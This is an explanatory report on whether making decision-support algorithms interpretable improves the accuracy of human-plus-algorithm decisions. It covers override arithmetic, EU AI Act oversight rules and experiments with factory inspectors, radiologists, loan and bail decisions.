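# Interpretable algorithms and human overrides: the effect on overall decision accuracy

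## What interpretability and the power to overrule mean

Many of the algorithms that companies, hospitals and public offices use only recommend an answer, and a person decides whether to follow it. At Tapestry, the New York company behind the Coach and Kate Spade brands, an algorithm recommends how many handbags to send to each shop, and employees called allocators make the decision. If they send the wrong number, the shop runs out or ends the season with unsold stock. Brown's *Why employees are more likely to second-guess interpretable algorithms* describes one of the algorithms the allocators have used, a weighted average of sales over the previous three weeks.

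In an invented example, a shop sold 5, 10 and then 8 bags of one design, and the weights are 0.2, 0.3 and 0.5, so the latest week counts most. The weighted average is 0.2 × 5 + 0.3 × 10 + 0.5 × 8 = 8. The algorithm's *recommendation*, its proposed answer in this case, is therefore to send eight bags. An allocator can accept it or send a different number, perhaps twelve because of a street festival next weekend. Sending twelve would be an *override*, a final decision that departs from the recommendation. *Adherence* is the share of recommendations, correct or not, that people accept.

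A *helpful override* replaces a wrong recommendation with the right answer, and a *harmful override* replaces a correct recommendation with a wrong answer. When the decision is a quantity, an override often replaces one error with another. For example, the algorithm recommends eight bags, the allocator sends twelve, and the shop needed ten. Whether that override helped depends on how much a missed sale costs compared with an unsold bag. The company cares most about *aggregate accuracy*, the share of all final decisions that are right, counting both accepted recommendations and overrides. People can learn how they are doing from *outcome feedback*, which means telling them after a decision what the right answer was. Shops can provide only part of this feedback, because if all twelve bags sell, nobody finds out whether the shop could have sold fifteen.

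### Three things called interpretability

Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues (2018), in *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability*, found no consensus on how to define or measure interpretability. Molnar, in *Interpretability*, gives two working definitions from earlier writers: the degree to which a person can understand the cause of a decision, and the degree to which a person can consistently predict the model's result. A program can be interpretable in the second sense but not the first. For example, an allocator with two years' experience of an opaque program may predict its output rather well but have no idea how the program produces it.

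A more practical difficulty is that the word covers three different things that a company could give its staff.

An *interpretable model* is simple enough for its user to follow how inputs lead to the output. Examples include the three-week average, a points system that a doctor or a judge can memorise, and a linear regression with few inputs, which multiplies each input by a fixed number and adds up the results. A model whose arithmetic is visible can still be hard to follow. In an experiment on apartment prices, Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues found that people could predict the output of a two-input model better than that of an eight-input model, even though the workings of both were equally visible.

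An *explanation* is information, shown with a recommendation, about why the algorithm made it. Developers usually add explanations to models too complex to follow directly. One common technique runs the complex model on cases very similar to the one at hand, fits a simple model to the results, and shows the user the simple model's weights. An allocator might then read that recent sales raised the recommendation by five bags and an approaching holiday raised it by three. These figures describe the simple model and may not reflect how the complex one works, and the allocator has no easy way to tell whether they do. Other techniques estimate which past examples most influenced the model, or draw pictures of its behaviour.

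In the remaining sense, a model is interpretable if its users are told which inputs it uses, but not how it combines them. An allocator who knows only that a program uses past sales, promotions and holidays cannot recompute its recommendation, but does know that the program has no data on the roadworks outside a particular shop. That may be the most useful fact for deciding when to overrule it.

A *black box*, by contrast, shows its user a recommendation without reasons. Some experiments reveal slightly more. Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues asked participants a question about the number of inputs before they began, so even those assigned to a black box had learned something about it. The word "interpretable" can also be ambiguous. Molnar uses it interchangeably with "explainable" and reserves "explanation" for accounts of single predictions, so both a simple model and an opaque model with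 explanations attached can count as interpretable. A result about one is weak evidence about the other, because only the user of the simple model sees the actual calculation.

### Two kinds of comparison

Studies of interpretability also differ in what they compare. Some vary how much of a single model people can see, while others replace a complex model with a simpler one.

In the apartment experiment, Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues asked 1,250 people recruited online to estimate apartment sale prices on the Upper West Side of New York. One group worked without a model. The other four groups saw the same apartments and the same predicted price for each, but the researchers varied whether participants could see the regression's coefficients and whether the model used two inputs or eight. Changing the number of inputs would normally change the predictions too, but the researchers had chosen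 models of almost equal accuracy whose rounded predictions were identical for every apartment in the experiment. Any difference in behaviour among the four groups therefore came from how the model was presented.

Replacing the model is closer to the choice many companies face, but the results are harder to interpret. *Why Providing Humans with Interpretable Algorithms May, Counterintuitively, Lead to Lower Decision-making Performance* (DeStefano, Kellogg and colleagues, 2022) compared Tapestry's three-week average with a machine-learning model, which finds patterns in past data instead of following a rule somebody wrote. The machine-learning model drew on 16 weeks of data and on promotions and holidays. Allocators accepted the opaque machine-learning model's recommendations more often. DeStefano and colleagues describe the two models as similar in performance, which answers the obvious objection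 that allocators simply followed the better model. Still, two models that are right equally often can go wrong in different shops. Allocators may have overruled the average more because they could see how it worked, or partly because it made errors that experienced staff notice.

If an experiment compares a simple model with a complex one and the two differ in accuracy, the result combines that difference with any difference in how people respond to the models. Suppose the complex model is right in 90 cases out of 100 and the simple one in 85. Staff who accept every recommendation will make five more mistakes with the simple model, whether or not they can see how it works. For the simple model to produce better decisions overall, it would have to improve their overrides by more than five cases in 100. Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues cite evidence that simple, transparent models can be as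 accurate as complex ones, though they may not be in a given task.

### Why people keep the last word

In-Mind's *Why putting humans in the loop can make decision-making with AI worse* argues that teams of people and AI often do worse than the AI would alone. Even if algorithms are often more accurate than the people who use them, employers and legislators have several reasons for keeping a person in charge rather than letting the algorithms decide.

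One purpose of letting a person overrule an algorithm is accountability. A patient or a rejected applicant wants somebody who can answer for the decision and put it right. How well this works depends on whether that person has real authority. In the opinion piece *Under the EU AI Act, the human in the loop is probably you*, McClune (2026) complains that new rules call for an overseer with competence, training and authority, but nobody says exactly who that person is.

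Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, restricts decisions that rest solely on automated processing and seriously affect a person. EDRi (2026), a network of digital rights organisations, describes the present rule as a prohibition with limited exceptions and criticises a proposal to move away from it. National governments agreed their negotiating position on the wider package of data protection changes on 21 October 2026, according to the Council of the EU's *Digital rulebook* (2026), but the existing rule still stands.

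People may also have information that the model lacks, such as the street festival. A field experiment in Peru suggests that such information may matter. In *Automated Assignment and Bureaucrat Productivity*, Ferreira and Cermeño León (2026) worked with the country's environmental enforcement agency and randomly gave analysts lists of cases drawn up by either a manager or an algorithm. Replacing the managers with the algorithm cut the share of cases that analysts finished on time by 5 percentage points. The managers may well have had information about the cases and the analysts that the algorithm lacked, though a badly designed algorithm could produce the same drop. The managers also had no role in drawing up the algorithm's lists, so the experiment does not show how they would have done if they could see and change them.

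People also tend to accept an algorithm more readily when they can review and modify its output, according to earlier research cited by Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues. An employer might let staff overrule an algorithm for that reason alone, expecting them to do so rarely.

### What the EU AI Act requires

Articles 13 and 14 of the EU's AI Act link transparency with the power to overrule in "high-risk" systems. These include AI used for purposes such as hiring, credit scoring and border control, as well as AI in certain regulated products, but would not include a program for allocating handbags.

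*Article 13*, in the European Commission's text, requires providers (the companies that develop a system or market it as their own) to make its operation transparent enough for deployers (the organisations that use it) to interpret the output and use it appropriately. Providers must supply instructions that state, among other things, the system's accuracy, the known circumstances that may affect it, and the measures for human oversight. They must also include details of the input data "when appropriate" and information that helps to explain the output "where applicable". The article does not require a simple model, so an opaque one with good documentation and some means of interpreting its output could comply.

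The European Commission's text of *Article 14* requires providers to deliver the system so that the people overseeing it can understand its capacities and limits, interpret its output correctly, stop it, and decide in any particular situation to disregard, override or reverse its output. For remote biometric identification, such as picking out a face in a crowd, at least two competent people must also separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it, with some exceptions for policing and border control.

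Overseers must also be able to stay aware of *automation bias*, the tendency to rely on a system's output automatically or too much. Article 14 has no matching provision about people who reject good advice. *Automation bias in the AI Act*, a legal analysis, criticises the automation bias provision for putting the duty mainly on providers, because a system's design and the context of its use both contribute to the bias, and deployers control much of that context.

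In December 2026 neither article applies yet. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed both to 2 December 2027 for the high-risk uses listed in the Act's Annex III, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products. Systems already on the market by those dates must comply only if their design changes significantly, but providers and deployers of systems meant for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 regardless. Late technical standards were one reason for the delay. According to the European Parliament's research note *AI Act* (2025, last updated October 2026), the European standards bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025 and had published only one harmonised standard, on quality management, by the time of the update.

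The European Commission's *Timeline for the Implementation of the EU AI Act* lists other parts of the Act that already apply, including the bans on certain practices, the rules for general-purpose models and the "transparency rules" of Article 50. Article 50 covers matters such as labelling synthetic content, and does not help an employee weigh a recommendation.

### Aversion, reliance and two opposed expectations

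*Algorithm aversion* is people's reluctance to accept an algorithm's advice, even where the algorithm outperforms them. Brown notes that it is especially common where outcomes are highly uncertain, as in medicine and investing. Researchers can only infer this disposition from what people do, but they can count cases of *under-reliance*, which means overruling correct recommendations. An allocator with no aversion to algorithms may still under-rely on one through misjudgement. *Over-reliance* is the opposite error of accepting wrong recommendations.

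One person can both over-rely and under-rely on an algorithm, and their adherence rate will not reveal it. Suppose an algorithm is right in 80 cases out of 100 and an employee accepts 80 of its recommendations. Those may be the 80 correct ones, or they may be 60 correct ones and all 20 wrong ones. Adherence is 80 per cent either way, but the second employee over-relied in 20 cases and under-relied in another 20. For this reason, Raees and Papangelis (2026), in *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, a review of 22 experimental studies, distinguish reliance from "appropriate reliance", the ability to tell correct advice from incorrect and act on the difference. They distinguish both from trust, which is an attitude. Someone may distrust a system and still have to use it.

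Many people believe that users will rely on an algorithm more if they can see its reasons. *Will We Trust What We Don't Understand?*, an experimental paper on trust in AI, presents the argument for this before testing it. People are often unwilling to adopt algorithms that outperform them, perhaps partly because they do not trust a process they cannot understand. If so, showing reasons should reduce under-reliance. The contrary expectation is that people will use the algorithm less, because reasons give them something to argue with. A user who sees only a number has no specific reasoning to criticize. A user who sees the rule can look for what it leaves out, and may be right about the omission or may only feel sure of it.

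Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues preregistered their hypotheses. They predicted that, on ordinary apartments, people would stay closer to a visible two-input model than to a hidden eight-input one. They didn't predict a direction for two odd apartments, which had more bathrooms than bedrooms and which the model priced much too high. Someone who understood the model might be better able to correct it, or might follow it more closely because its method made sense.

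The allocator with the three-week average is in the same position. The allocator can see how the figure was calculated and may send eight bags because the arithmetic is correct. Or the allocator may notice that the week with ten sales included a public holiday, and send six. This override is helpful if the holiday explains the sales and the shop needs six, but harmful if the design is becoming more popular and the shop could have sold all eight.

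## How to count accuracy when people and an algorithm share decisions

A company gains from showing its allocators how the three-week average works only if the corrections they then make are worth more than the new mistakes over a whole season. Counting them is easiest in a task where every answer is either right or wrong, such as approving or refusing a loan. Three numbers are enough:

- *a*, the algorithm's accuracy, is the share of its recommendations that are correct.
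- *h* is the share of its correct recommendations that people overrule.
- *c* is the share of its wrong recommendations that people replace with the right answer.

A final decision can be right because someone accepted a correct recommendation, which happens in a(1 − h) of all cases, or because someone replaced a wrong recommendation with the right answer, which happens in (1 − a)c of them. Adding these gives

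aggregate accuracy = a(1 − h) + (1 − a)c.

Suppose an algorithm is right about 80 of 100 loan applications. Staff overrule 10% of its correct recommendations and correct 30% of its wrong ones. That makes eight harmful overrides and six helpful ones, so 78 final decisions are right, two fewer than if the algorithm had decided alone. In general, the accuracy of the final decisions is a + (1 − a)c − ah, where a is the algorithm's accuracy, (1 − a)c is the share of all decisions that staff correct, and ah is the share that they make wrong.

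### The break-even condition

If the lender now shows its staff how the same algorithm works, a stays where it was and only h and c can move. Aggregate accuracy changes by

(1 − a) × (change in c) − a × (change in h),

so seeing the workings helps only if (1 − a) times the change in c exceeds a times the change in h.

Suppose that staff who understand the algorithm become better at catching its errors, and c rises from 0.30 to 0.50. They also become more willing to override it, and h rises from 0.10 to 0.20. They now correct 10 of the 20 wrong recommendations but keep only 64 of the 80 correct ones, so accuracy falls from 78% to 74%. A manager who reviewed only the algorithm's errors would see an improvement, because staff caught ten instead of six, but would miss the eight additional harmful overrides.

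For accuracy to stay the same, c would have had to rise by 40 points, to 0.70. An algorithm that is right 80% of the time makes four correct recommendations for every wrong one, so a one-point rise in h cancels a four-point rise in c. At a = 0.9, offsetting that one-point rise takes nine points of c, and at a = 0.99 it takes ninety-nine. A large enough rise in h can't be offset at all. At a = 0.9, if h rises by more than about 11 points, accuracy falls even if staff go from catching none of the algorithm's errors to catching all of them.

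Under the same weights, interpretability helps if it makes people overrule the algorithm less. In an experiment with medical students, Khanna, Wang and colleagues (2025) found that explanations raised accuracy by 6.3 points in the 73% of cases where the AI was right and lowered it by 4.9 points in the other 27%, for a net gain of about 3.3 points.

Few experiments report h and c directly, but they can often be worked out. Schoeffer, Jakubik and colleagues (2024), in *AI Reliance and Decision Quality*, broke down the results of two earlier experiments on two-option tasks into correct and wrong overrides. One, by Liu and colleagues (2021), compared static explanations with interactive ones. The other, an experiment of Schoeffer's on explanations and fairness, compared recommendations without explanations, explanations that highlighted only features relevant to the task, and explanations that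 highlighted gendered features. Dividing the overrides by the number of correct or wrong recommendations gives these approximate values:

| Experiment and condition | a | h | c | Aggregate accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Liu and colleagues, static explanations | 67.4% | 15% | 13% | 61.5% |
| Liu and colleagues, interactive explanations | 67.4% | 14% | 8% | 60.7% |
| Schoeffer's experiment, no explanations | 57.1% | 33% | 50% | 59.5% |
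| Schoeffer's experiment, task-relevant features | 57.1% | 34% | 45% | 56.9% |
| Schoeffer's experiment, gendered features | 57.1% | 37% | 52% | 58.0% |

The explanations with gendered features had the same effect as in the invented loan example, on a smaller scale. Participants who saw them caught slightly more of the algorithm's errors than those who saw no explanation, but made fewer correct decisions overall, because h was about four points higher and c only about two. These differences are too small to support a general conclusion. They show that the pattern can occur even with an algorithm that is right only 57% of the time, where a 1.3-point rise in c is enough to offset a one-point rise in h.

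### A less accurate model, and more people using it

The condition above assumes that the model stays the same and that people use it in every case. Companies often have to relax both assumptions.

If the only interpretable model available is a simpler one, a may fall. If h and c stay the same, aggregate accuracy then falls by the loss in a multiplied by (1 − h − c). When staff accept every recommendation, aggregate accuracy falls as much as the model's. With h = 0.10 and c = 0.30, a five-point loss in the model's accuracy lowers aggregate accuracy by only three points, because staff would have wrongly overridden some of the correct recommendations they no longer receive, and they correct some of the additional wrong ones. A company's decisions can therefore lose less accuracy than its model does. This calculation assumes that people notice the simpler model's extra mistakes as readily as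 the others. They might notice them more easily, for example if the model ignores holidays that everybody knows about.

The other adjustment favours interpretability, because some people will not use a black box at all and will decide unaided instead. Let u be the share of cases in which people use the algorithm, and s their accuracy when they decide without it. Accuracy over all cases is then u times the aggregate accuracy from the formula, plus (1 − u)s. Suppose loan officers are right 65% of the time unaided. They use the black box in 60% of cases and reach 78% accuracy with it, so their overall accuracy is 72.8%. They use the interpretable version in 90% of cases and reach only 74% with it because they make more harmful overrides, but the extra use raises their overall accuracy slightly, to 73.1%.

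The value of adoption depends on the gap between aided and unaided accuracy, which varies widely between tasks. Xu, Dahmani and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks*, gave the same questions to people recruited online and to a small language model, GPT-5-mini. Individuals were right 43.5% of the time and the model 68.9%. The model's accuracy was 29 points higher on questions about long texts, but only four points higher on one test of spotting deception. The participants were not specialists, and many of the questions were very hard, so the average gap is a poor guide to what a hospital or a bank would gain.

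Xu and colleagues also showed people the model's two most likely answers, with a brief explanation of each, on the questions where it was least confident. Accuracy rose from 28.4% to 38.3%, slightly above the model's own 37.7%. The rise was 17.4 points on questions the model had answered correctly and a statistically insignificant 5.3 points on those it had got wrong. Weighted by how often the model was right, the questions it had answered correctly account for about two thirds of the total gain, so most of the benefit came from people adopting the model's correct answers.

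The same study suggests how high c can go. The model was wrong and the human answer right on only 8.9% of questions. Since the model was wrong on about 31%, people who could correct only the errors on which their own unaided answer was right would reach a c of just under 0.3, and only if they recognised every such case. A program that chose between the human's and the model's answers based on how confident each was gained only 0.4 points over the model alone.

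Persuading people to use an algorithm more often also does not improve accuracy if their decisions are equally accurate with and without it. *Does AI help humans make better decisions?* (Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues, 2024) analysed a randomised trial in Dane County, Wisconsin, where a judge deciding whether to require cash bail received an algorithm's recommendation in some cases and not in others. The recommendations made no significant difference to how often the judge was wrong.

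A study should not count the same reluctance twice. An officer who opens the program, ignores it and writes down an opinion they already held could count as a non-user, which lowers u, or as someone who overrules the program whenever the two answers differ, which raises h and c. Either is defensible, but the study should choose one.

### Why adherence does not settle accuracy

An interpretable model's adherence rate, the share of its recommendations that people accept, does not determine how accurate the final decisions are. Companies usually know this rate long before they know which decisions were right. Schoeffer and colleagues work out how widely accuracy can vary at a single rate. In their example, an algorithm makes ten two-option recommendations, seven of them correct, and a person accepts seven of the ten, so adherence is 70%. If the person overrides only the three wrong recommendations,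 all ten final decisions are right. If one of the three overrides falls on a correct recommendation instead, that decision becomes wrong and one of the algorithm's errors remains, so accuracy drops to 80%. With two misplaced overrides it is 60%, and with three it is 40%.

If an algorithm's accuracy in a two-option task is a, and people accept a share A of its recommendations, the accuracy of the final decisions over a large number of cases can range from |a + A − 1| to 1 − |a − A|. When a and A are both 0.7, this range is 40% to 100%. The range is narrower for a better algorithm (80% to 100% if both are 0.9), and if people accept every recommendation, the final accuracy equals a.

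Someone who cannot tell good recommendations from bad overrules correct and wrong ones at the same rate, so h = c. On average, this person's accuracy will be between these extremes but below the algorithm's own. Schoeffer and colleagues calculate that with 70% algorithm accuracy and 70% adherence, the person would be right 58% of the time, 12 percentage points below the algorithm. If the algorithm is better than chance, overruling it at random lowers expected accuracy, even when the number of overrides matches the number of errors. In the experiment by Liu and colleagues, h was slightly higher than c, so participants' overrides were no better than random.

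Some ability to tell good advice from bad is not enough either, because people improve on the algorithm only if c divided by h exceeds a divided by (1 − a). The loan officers who saw the workings did have this ability, as they overruled wrong recommendations at two and a half times the rate of correct ones, but with an 80% accurate algorithm they needed a ratio above four. This may explain some disagreements about whether human judgement "adds value", since a person can know something useful about when the algorithm fails and still make the decisions worse by overruling it too readily.

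Two changes in presentation can therefore raise accuracy equally, one by lowering adherence and the other by raising it. Schoeffer and colleagues imagine people who accept half the recommendations of a 70% accurate algorithm at random, and are right half the time. One kind of explanation cuts adherence to 30%, but every recommendation people accept is correct. Another kind raises adherence to 90%, but people override only correct recommendations. Accuracy is 60% in both cases. People who saw the first kind catch every error but reject more than half of the good advice, while people who saw the second catch no errors. A company that wants its staff to check the algorithm would be mistaken to treat the two explanations as equivalent.

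A high override rate can be enough to show that people's decisions are less accurate than the algorithm's. To beat the algorithm, more than half of their overrides must correct an error, and they can't correct more errors than the algorithm makes. If the algorithm is right 90% of the time and staff overrule more than 20% of its recommendations, their decisions must be less accurate than its own. Schoeffer and colleagues give the general threshold as an adherence of 2a − 1, where a is the algorithm's accuracy. There is no matching threshold for people who overrule too little, because even a single override improves on the algorithm if it is correct.

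Small experiments are also hard to interpret because random overrides sometimes succeed. With ten decisions, a 70% accurate algorithm and 70% adherence, a person who overrides at random has an 18% chance of beating the algorithm. With 100 decisions, a 60% accurate algorithm and 95% adherence, the chance is about 31%. A person who accepts nearly every recommendation and is lucky with the rest can therefore appear to have improved the decisions.

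Of the 22 experimental studies that Raees and Papangelis reviewed, 16 reported the accuracy of final decisions and eight reported how often people agreed with the AI. Thirteen measured over-reliance, but only eight measured under-reliance. In a two-option task, the rate of over-reliance is 1 − c and the rate of under-reliance is h. Less over-reliance therefore means a higher c, but readers also need h to tell whether decisions improved.

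### More than two options, and errors of unequal cost

In a two-option task, rejecting a wrong answer leaves only the right one, but a doctor who rejects a wrong diagnosis may choose another wrong one. The formula still holds because c includes only correct replacements, but c now depends on both noticing the error and knowing the right answer. Suppose a = 0.8 and h = 0.1, and people reject half of the wrong recommendations. With two options, c is 0.5 and accuracy is 82%, better than the algorithm's 80%. With four options, if people have to guess among the other three, c drops to about 0.17 and accuracy to about 75%. An explanation that reveals a flaw in the algorithm's reasoning without indicating the right answer may therefore improve accuracy in a yes-or-no decision but reduce it in a diagnosis. Schoeffer and colleagues limit their analysis to two-option decisions, the kind that researchers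 study most, and note that extending it would require accounting for overrides that replace one wrong answer with another.

When the decision is a quantity, such as how many handbags to allocate, few recommendations are exactly right, so accuracy needs a different count. The natural replacement for h and c is the cost that overrides save by moving closer to the right number, minus the cost they add by moving further from it. One very bad override can then outweigh many slightly helpful ones.

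Even when there are only two options, one kind of error can also be worse than the other. In the bail trial, a *false positive* means demanding cash bail from someone who would have behaved well if released without it, and a *false negative* means releasing someone who then misses a court date or commits a crime. Ben-Michael and colleagues set the loss from a false negative at 1 and the loss from a false positive at a number that readers may choose according to their values. A decision system's total loss is the share of false negatives plus that number times the share of false positives. If the number is 1, the total loss is the share of decisions that are wrong, which is 1 minus ordinary accuracy.

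Suppose a judge overrules an algorithm's recommendation of cash bail in ten cases and releases the defendants without it. Six behave well and four offend, so the overrides raise accuracy. But they lower the total loss only if an unnecessary bail demand is more than two thirds as bad as a missed offence. Someone who thinks it is half as bad should prefer the algorithm's recommendations, even though they are less accurate.

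This matters in Dane County because the algorithm was harsher than the judge, and most overrides replaced cash bail with release. After seeing a recommendation, the judge departed from it in about a quarter of cases, and 162 of those 232 overrides were of this kind. Ben-Michael and colleagues compared the judge alone with the algorithm alone. For missed court dates, they found the judge preferable if a false positive was at least 1.63 times as bad as a false negative. For new violent crime, the judge was preferable at ratios of 0.35 and above. Below these ratios the data did not show which was better, and the algorithm was not clearly preferable at any ratio they tried. They used interim data, and courts learn how someone behaves on release only if a judge releases them, so the results are more uncertain than a simple count of errors would be.

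### Relying too much, or in the wrong cases

The formula shows whether decisions improved, but not what people did wrong or how much better they could have done. *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance* (Guo, Wu and colleagues, 2024) starts from an apparent contradiction in earlier experiments. When people with an algorithm do worse than the algorithm alone, they seem to have relied on it too little. Yet researchers who looked at the individual errors often found that most came from accepting wrong recommendations, which suggests that people relied on it too much.

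Guo and colleagues resolve this by imagining a person who has two answers to choose from, the algorithm's and the one that the person would have given unaided. Their *reliance level* is the probability of choosing the algorithm's answer when the two differ. Cases of agreement drop out, because nobody can tell from them whom the person followed. Three scores then serve as standards for the person's actual performance:

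- The *rational baseline* is the better of two fixed policies, always following the algorithm and always following one's own answer.
- The *rational benchmark* is the expected score of an ideal chooser who sees the case and both answers, knows how likely each is to be right, and picks the better bet every time.
- The *mis-reliant benchmark* is the best score the ideal chooser could get if forced to follow the algorithm exactly as often as the real person did.

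The gap between the rational benchmark and the mis-reliant benchmark is the *reliance loss*, which comes from following the algorithm too often or too seldom overall. The gap between the mis-reliant benchmark and the person's actual score is the *discrimination loss*, which comes from following the algorithm in the wrong cases. Guo and colleagues divide both losses by the distance between the baseline and the rational benchmark so that they can compare experiments with large and small potential gains.

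An officer and an algorithm again review 100 loan applications. They agree on 60 and are right on 54 of those. They disagree on the other 40. Thirty of these are ordinary applications, and the algorithm is right on 24 of them and the officer on 6. The other ten come from people with income abroad, and the algorithm is right on 3 of them and the officer on 7. Always following the algorithm gives 54 + 24 + 3 = 81 correct decisions, which is the baseline. The ideal chooser follows the algorithm on the ordinary applications and the officer on those with income abroad, and gets 54 + 24 + 7 = 85.

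An officer who follows the algorithm in all 40 disagreements scores 81. The four lost decisions are all reliance loss, because this officer relies on the algorithm too much. A colleague follows it in 30 of the 40, as often as the ideal chooser, but in 25 ordinary applications and 5 foreign ones, picked at random within each kind. This colleague can expect 80 correct decisions, and the five lost ones are all discrimination loss. The colleague needs to learn that the algorithm fails on foreign income, which general advice to trust it more or less would not teach.

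The ideal chooser in this example still accepts six wrong recommendations, all on ordinary applications where the algorithm was the better choice but happened to be wrong. A count of over-reliance would include all six, but Guo and colleagues do not treat them as mistakes because nobody could have identified them in advance from the information available. This standard is fairer than perfection, and it explains the contradiction they began with, since people can accept many wrong recommendations without relying on the algorithm too much.

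Guo and colleagues applied the framework to three published experiments. In one, by Bansal and colleagues (2021), people answered multiple-choice questions from a law school admission test with help from an AI about as accurate as they were. The teams did better than either the people or the AI alone, but adding explanations did not significantly improve their performance. Bansal and colleagues suspected that explanations had made people rely on the AI too much. Guo and colleagues confirmed that people followed the AI more often than the ideal chooser would have, but this did very little harm. Nearly all of the loss came from following it on the wrong questions, so making participants more sceptical in general would probably have achieved little.

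In another experiment, by Lai and Tan (2019), people tried to spot fake hotel reviews. The AI was so much more accurate than the participants that even the ideal chooser could barely improve on it. The experiment could therefore test whether explanations made people follow the AI, but could hardly test whether explanations helped people outperform it. Participants who were told how accurate the AI was had a smaller discrimination loss than those shown a heatmap of the words behind its answer, and a similar reliance loss.

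The framework has limits in the cases where companies most want to use it. It assumes a choice between two given answers, so it does not fit an allocator who would have sent fourteen bags, sees a recommendation of eight, and settles on eleven. The ideal chooser's score is also hard to estimate when every case is different, because a calculation based on past cases can credit the chooser with predicting outcomes that were due to luck. Guo and colleagues checked their conclusions with a more cautious estimate that groups similar cases together. Discrimination loss may also come from misjudging the algorithm or from misjudging oneself, and the two problems need different remedies.

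The hardest requirement to meet is a record of what the person would have decided alone. Experimenters can ask for an answer before showing the recommendation, and 20 of the 22 studies in Raees and Papangelis's review did so at least in part. But many workplaces show people the task and the recommendation together, as Schoeffer and colleagues point out. A lender with good repayment records may be able to estimate h and c from its files, but it would have to change how its officers work to separate reliance loss from discrimination loss.

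## The view that interpretability raises accuracy

People who favour interpretable algorithms expect them to change all three behaviours in the accuracy calculation. People who can see an algorithm's reasons should overrule fewer correct recommendations when those reasons are sound, which lowers h, and catch more errors when the reasons are bad, which raises c. They may also start to use an algorithm they would have ignored as a black box, which raises u, the share of cases in which people use the algorithm.

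Circuit board inspection illustrates the effects on h and c. Suppose an AI scores a photograph of a board as probably defective, but the inspector sees nothing wrong. With only the score, the inspector must search the whole board again or guess whether to trust the AI. If the AI also marks the suspicious area, the inspector can look there, then accept the recommendation if a component is missing or overrule it if the AI has flagged a speck of dust. An inspector who learns nothing from the mark can ignore it, so supporters see little risk in showing it.

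### Experiments with factory workers and radiologists

Senoner, Schallmoser and colleagues (2024), in *Explainable AI improves task performance in human-AI collaboration*, tested this idea on people doing tasks close to their normal work. In 2021, 48 workers at a Siemens factory in Switzerland each judged 200 images of circuit boards, 28 of which showed a defect. Every worker saw the AI's quality score for each board, and a randomly chosen group also saw a heatmap, a coloured overlay marking where the AI located the suspected defect. In early 2024, 113 radiologists in the United States did a similar task with 50 chest X-rays, seven of which showed a lung lesion.

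The main measure was *balanced accuracy*, the average of the share of good boards people passed and the share of defective boards they rejected. It gives the 28 defective boards as much weight as the 172 good ones. The last column of the table gives ordinary accuracy, estimated from the published rates.

| Participants | Correct recommendations accepted | Wrong recommendations overruled | Defects or lesions found | Balanced accuracy | All decisions right |
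|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Workers, score only | 93.5% | 86.4% | 82.0% | 88.6% | 93.3% |
| Workers, score and heatmap | 98.6% | 96.9% | 93.0% | 96.3% | 98.6% |
| Factory AI alone | – | – | 92.9% | 95.6% | 97.5% |
| Radiologists, score only | 72.4% | 57.7% | 90.4% | 79.1% | 70.9% |
| Radiologists, score and heatmap | 82.1% | 50.8% | 90.4% | 83.8% | 79.0% |
| X-ray AI alone | – | – | 71.4% | 82.2% | 90.0% |

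The factory result strongly supports this view. Workers with heatmaps accepted more of the correct recommendations and overruled more of the wrong ones, without taking longer. Nearly three quarters of them had a higher balanced accuracy than the AI alone. But the AI misjudged only five of the 200 boards, so catching more of its errors could add very little. Almost all of the gain came from fewer harmful overrides. Workers who saw only the score missed 18% of the defects, even though the AI flagged 93% of them. Presumably they often passed a flagged board because they couldn't find the fault.

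The radiologists' results support only half of the argument. With heatmaps, they accepted many more correct recommendations but overruled fewer wrong ones. The AI was right on 45 of the 50 X-rays, so the increase in h far outweighed the decrease in c, and accuracy rose by about eight points. The figures for wrong recommendations come from only five images in each experiment, so neither the workers' improvement nor the radiologists' decline is strong evidence about AI errors in general.

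Whether the radiologists improved on the AI depends on the measure. Those with heatmaps had slightly higher balanced accuracy than the AI but made more than twice as many errors. In a set of 50 X-rays, they found about 1.3 more lesions than the AI and raised nearly seven more false alarms. The extra false alarms are worth accepting if missing a lesion is more than about five times as bad as a false alarm, and many doctors would agree that it is. Senoner and colleagues point out that a false alarm may lead only to an extra scan.

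It is less clear why the heatmaps helped. Much of the benefit may have come from showing people where to look, rather than from letting experts compare the AI's reasons with their own knowledge, as the theory holds. When Senoner and colleagues repeated the factory task with people recruited online, heatmaps raised their balanced accuracy by 6.3 points, nearly as much as the workers' 7.7. An explanation of a loan decision or a sales forecast can't point to a visible fault the way a heatmap can.

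The researchers also told participants that the AI could make mistakes, but told none of them how often. The comparison therefore shows only that heatmaps are better than an unexplained score of unknown reliability. A company could tell its staff for free that the AI was right on more than 97% of boards, and workers who knew this might have trusted its warnings more even without a heatmap.

### Accepting more advice, good and bad

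Mishra, Holstein and colleagues (2026), in *When Modalities (Dis)Agree*, tested explanations in words with a newer kind of AI, the general-purpose language model GPT-5.1. They asked 240 people in Germany and Austria, all with some experience of buying or evaluating used cars, whether the asking prices of 16 cars were reasonable or too high. The model gave a verdict based on the photographs and technical specifications together, and the researchers selected the listings so that the verdict was right in exactly 75% of cases. Half of the participants also saw a short explanation of the verdict.

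Participants made the right decision about 62.5% of the time without explanations and 65.4% of the time with them. The increase was statistically significant only because the test Mishra and colleagues had registered in advance was one-sided, meaning it looked for an improvement and not for a change in either direction. Participants accepted 74.6% of correct recommendations with explanations and 69.9% without them. They overruled 37.7% of wrong recommendations with explanations and 40.0% without them, a difference small enough to be due to chance.

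Mishra and colleagues found that, with explanations, adherence rose by 4.7 points for correct recommendations and 2.3 points for wrong ones, but the two increases did not differ significantly. The second figure is imprecise because each participant saw only four wrong recommendations. Mishra and colleagues do not conclude that explanations helped people tell good advice from bad. The data fit a modest improvement in judgement, but they fit equally well with people simply agreeing with the AI more often.

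Agreeing with the AI more often would have been enough to raise accuracy in this experiment, because the AI was right 75% of the time and overriding it indiscriminately causes more errors than it corrects. Even the most accurate group was right only 66.9% of the time, so every group would have done better on average by accepting every recommendation.

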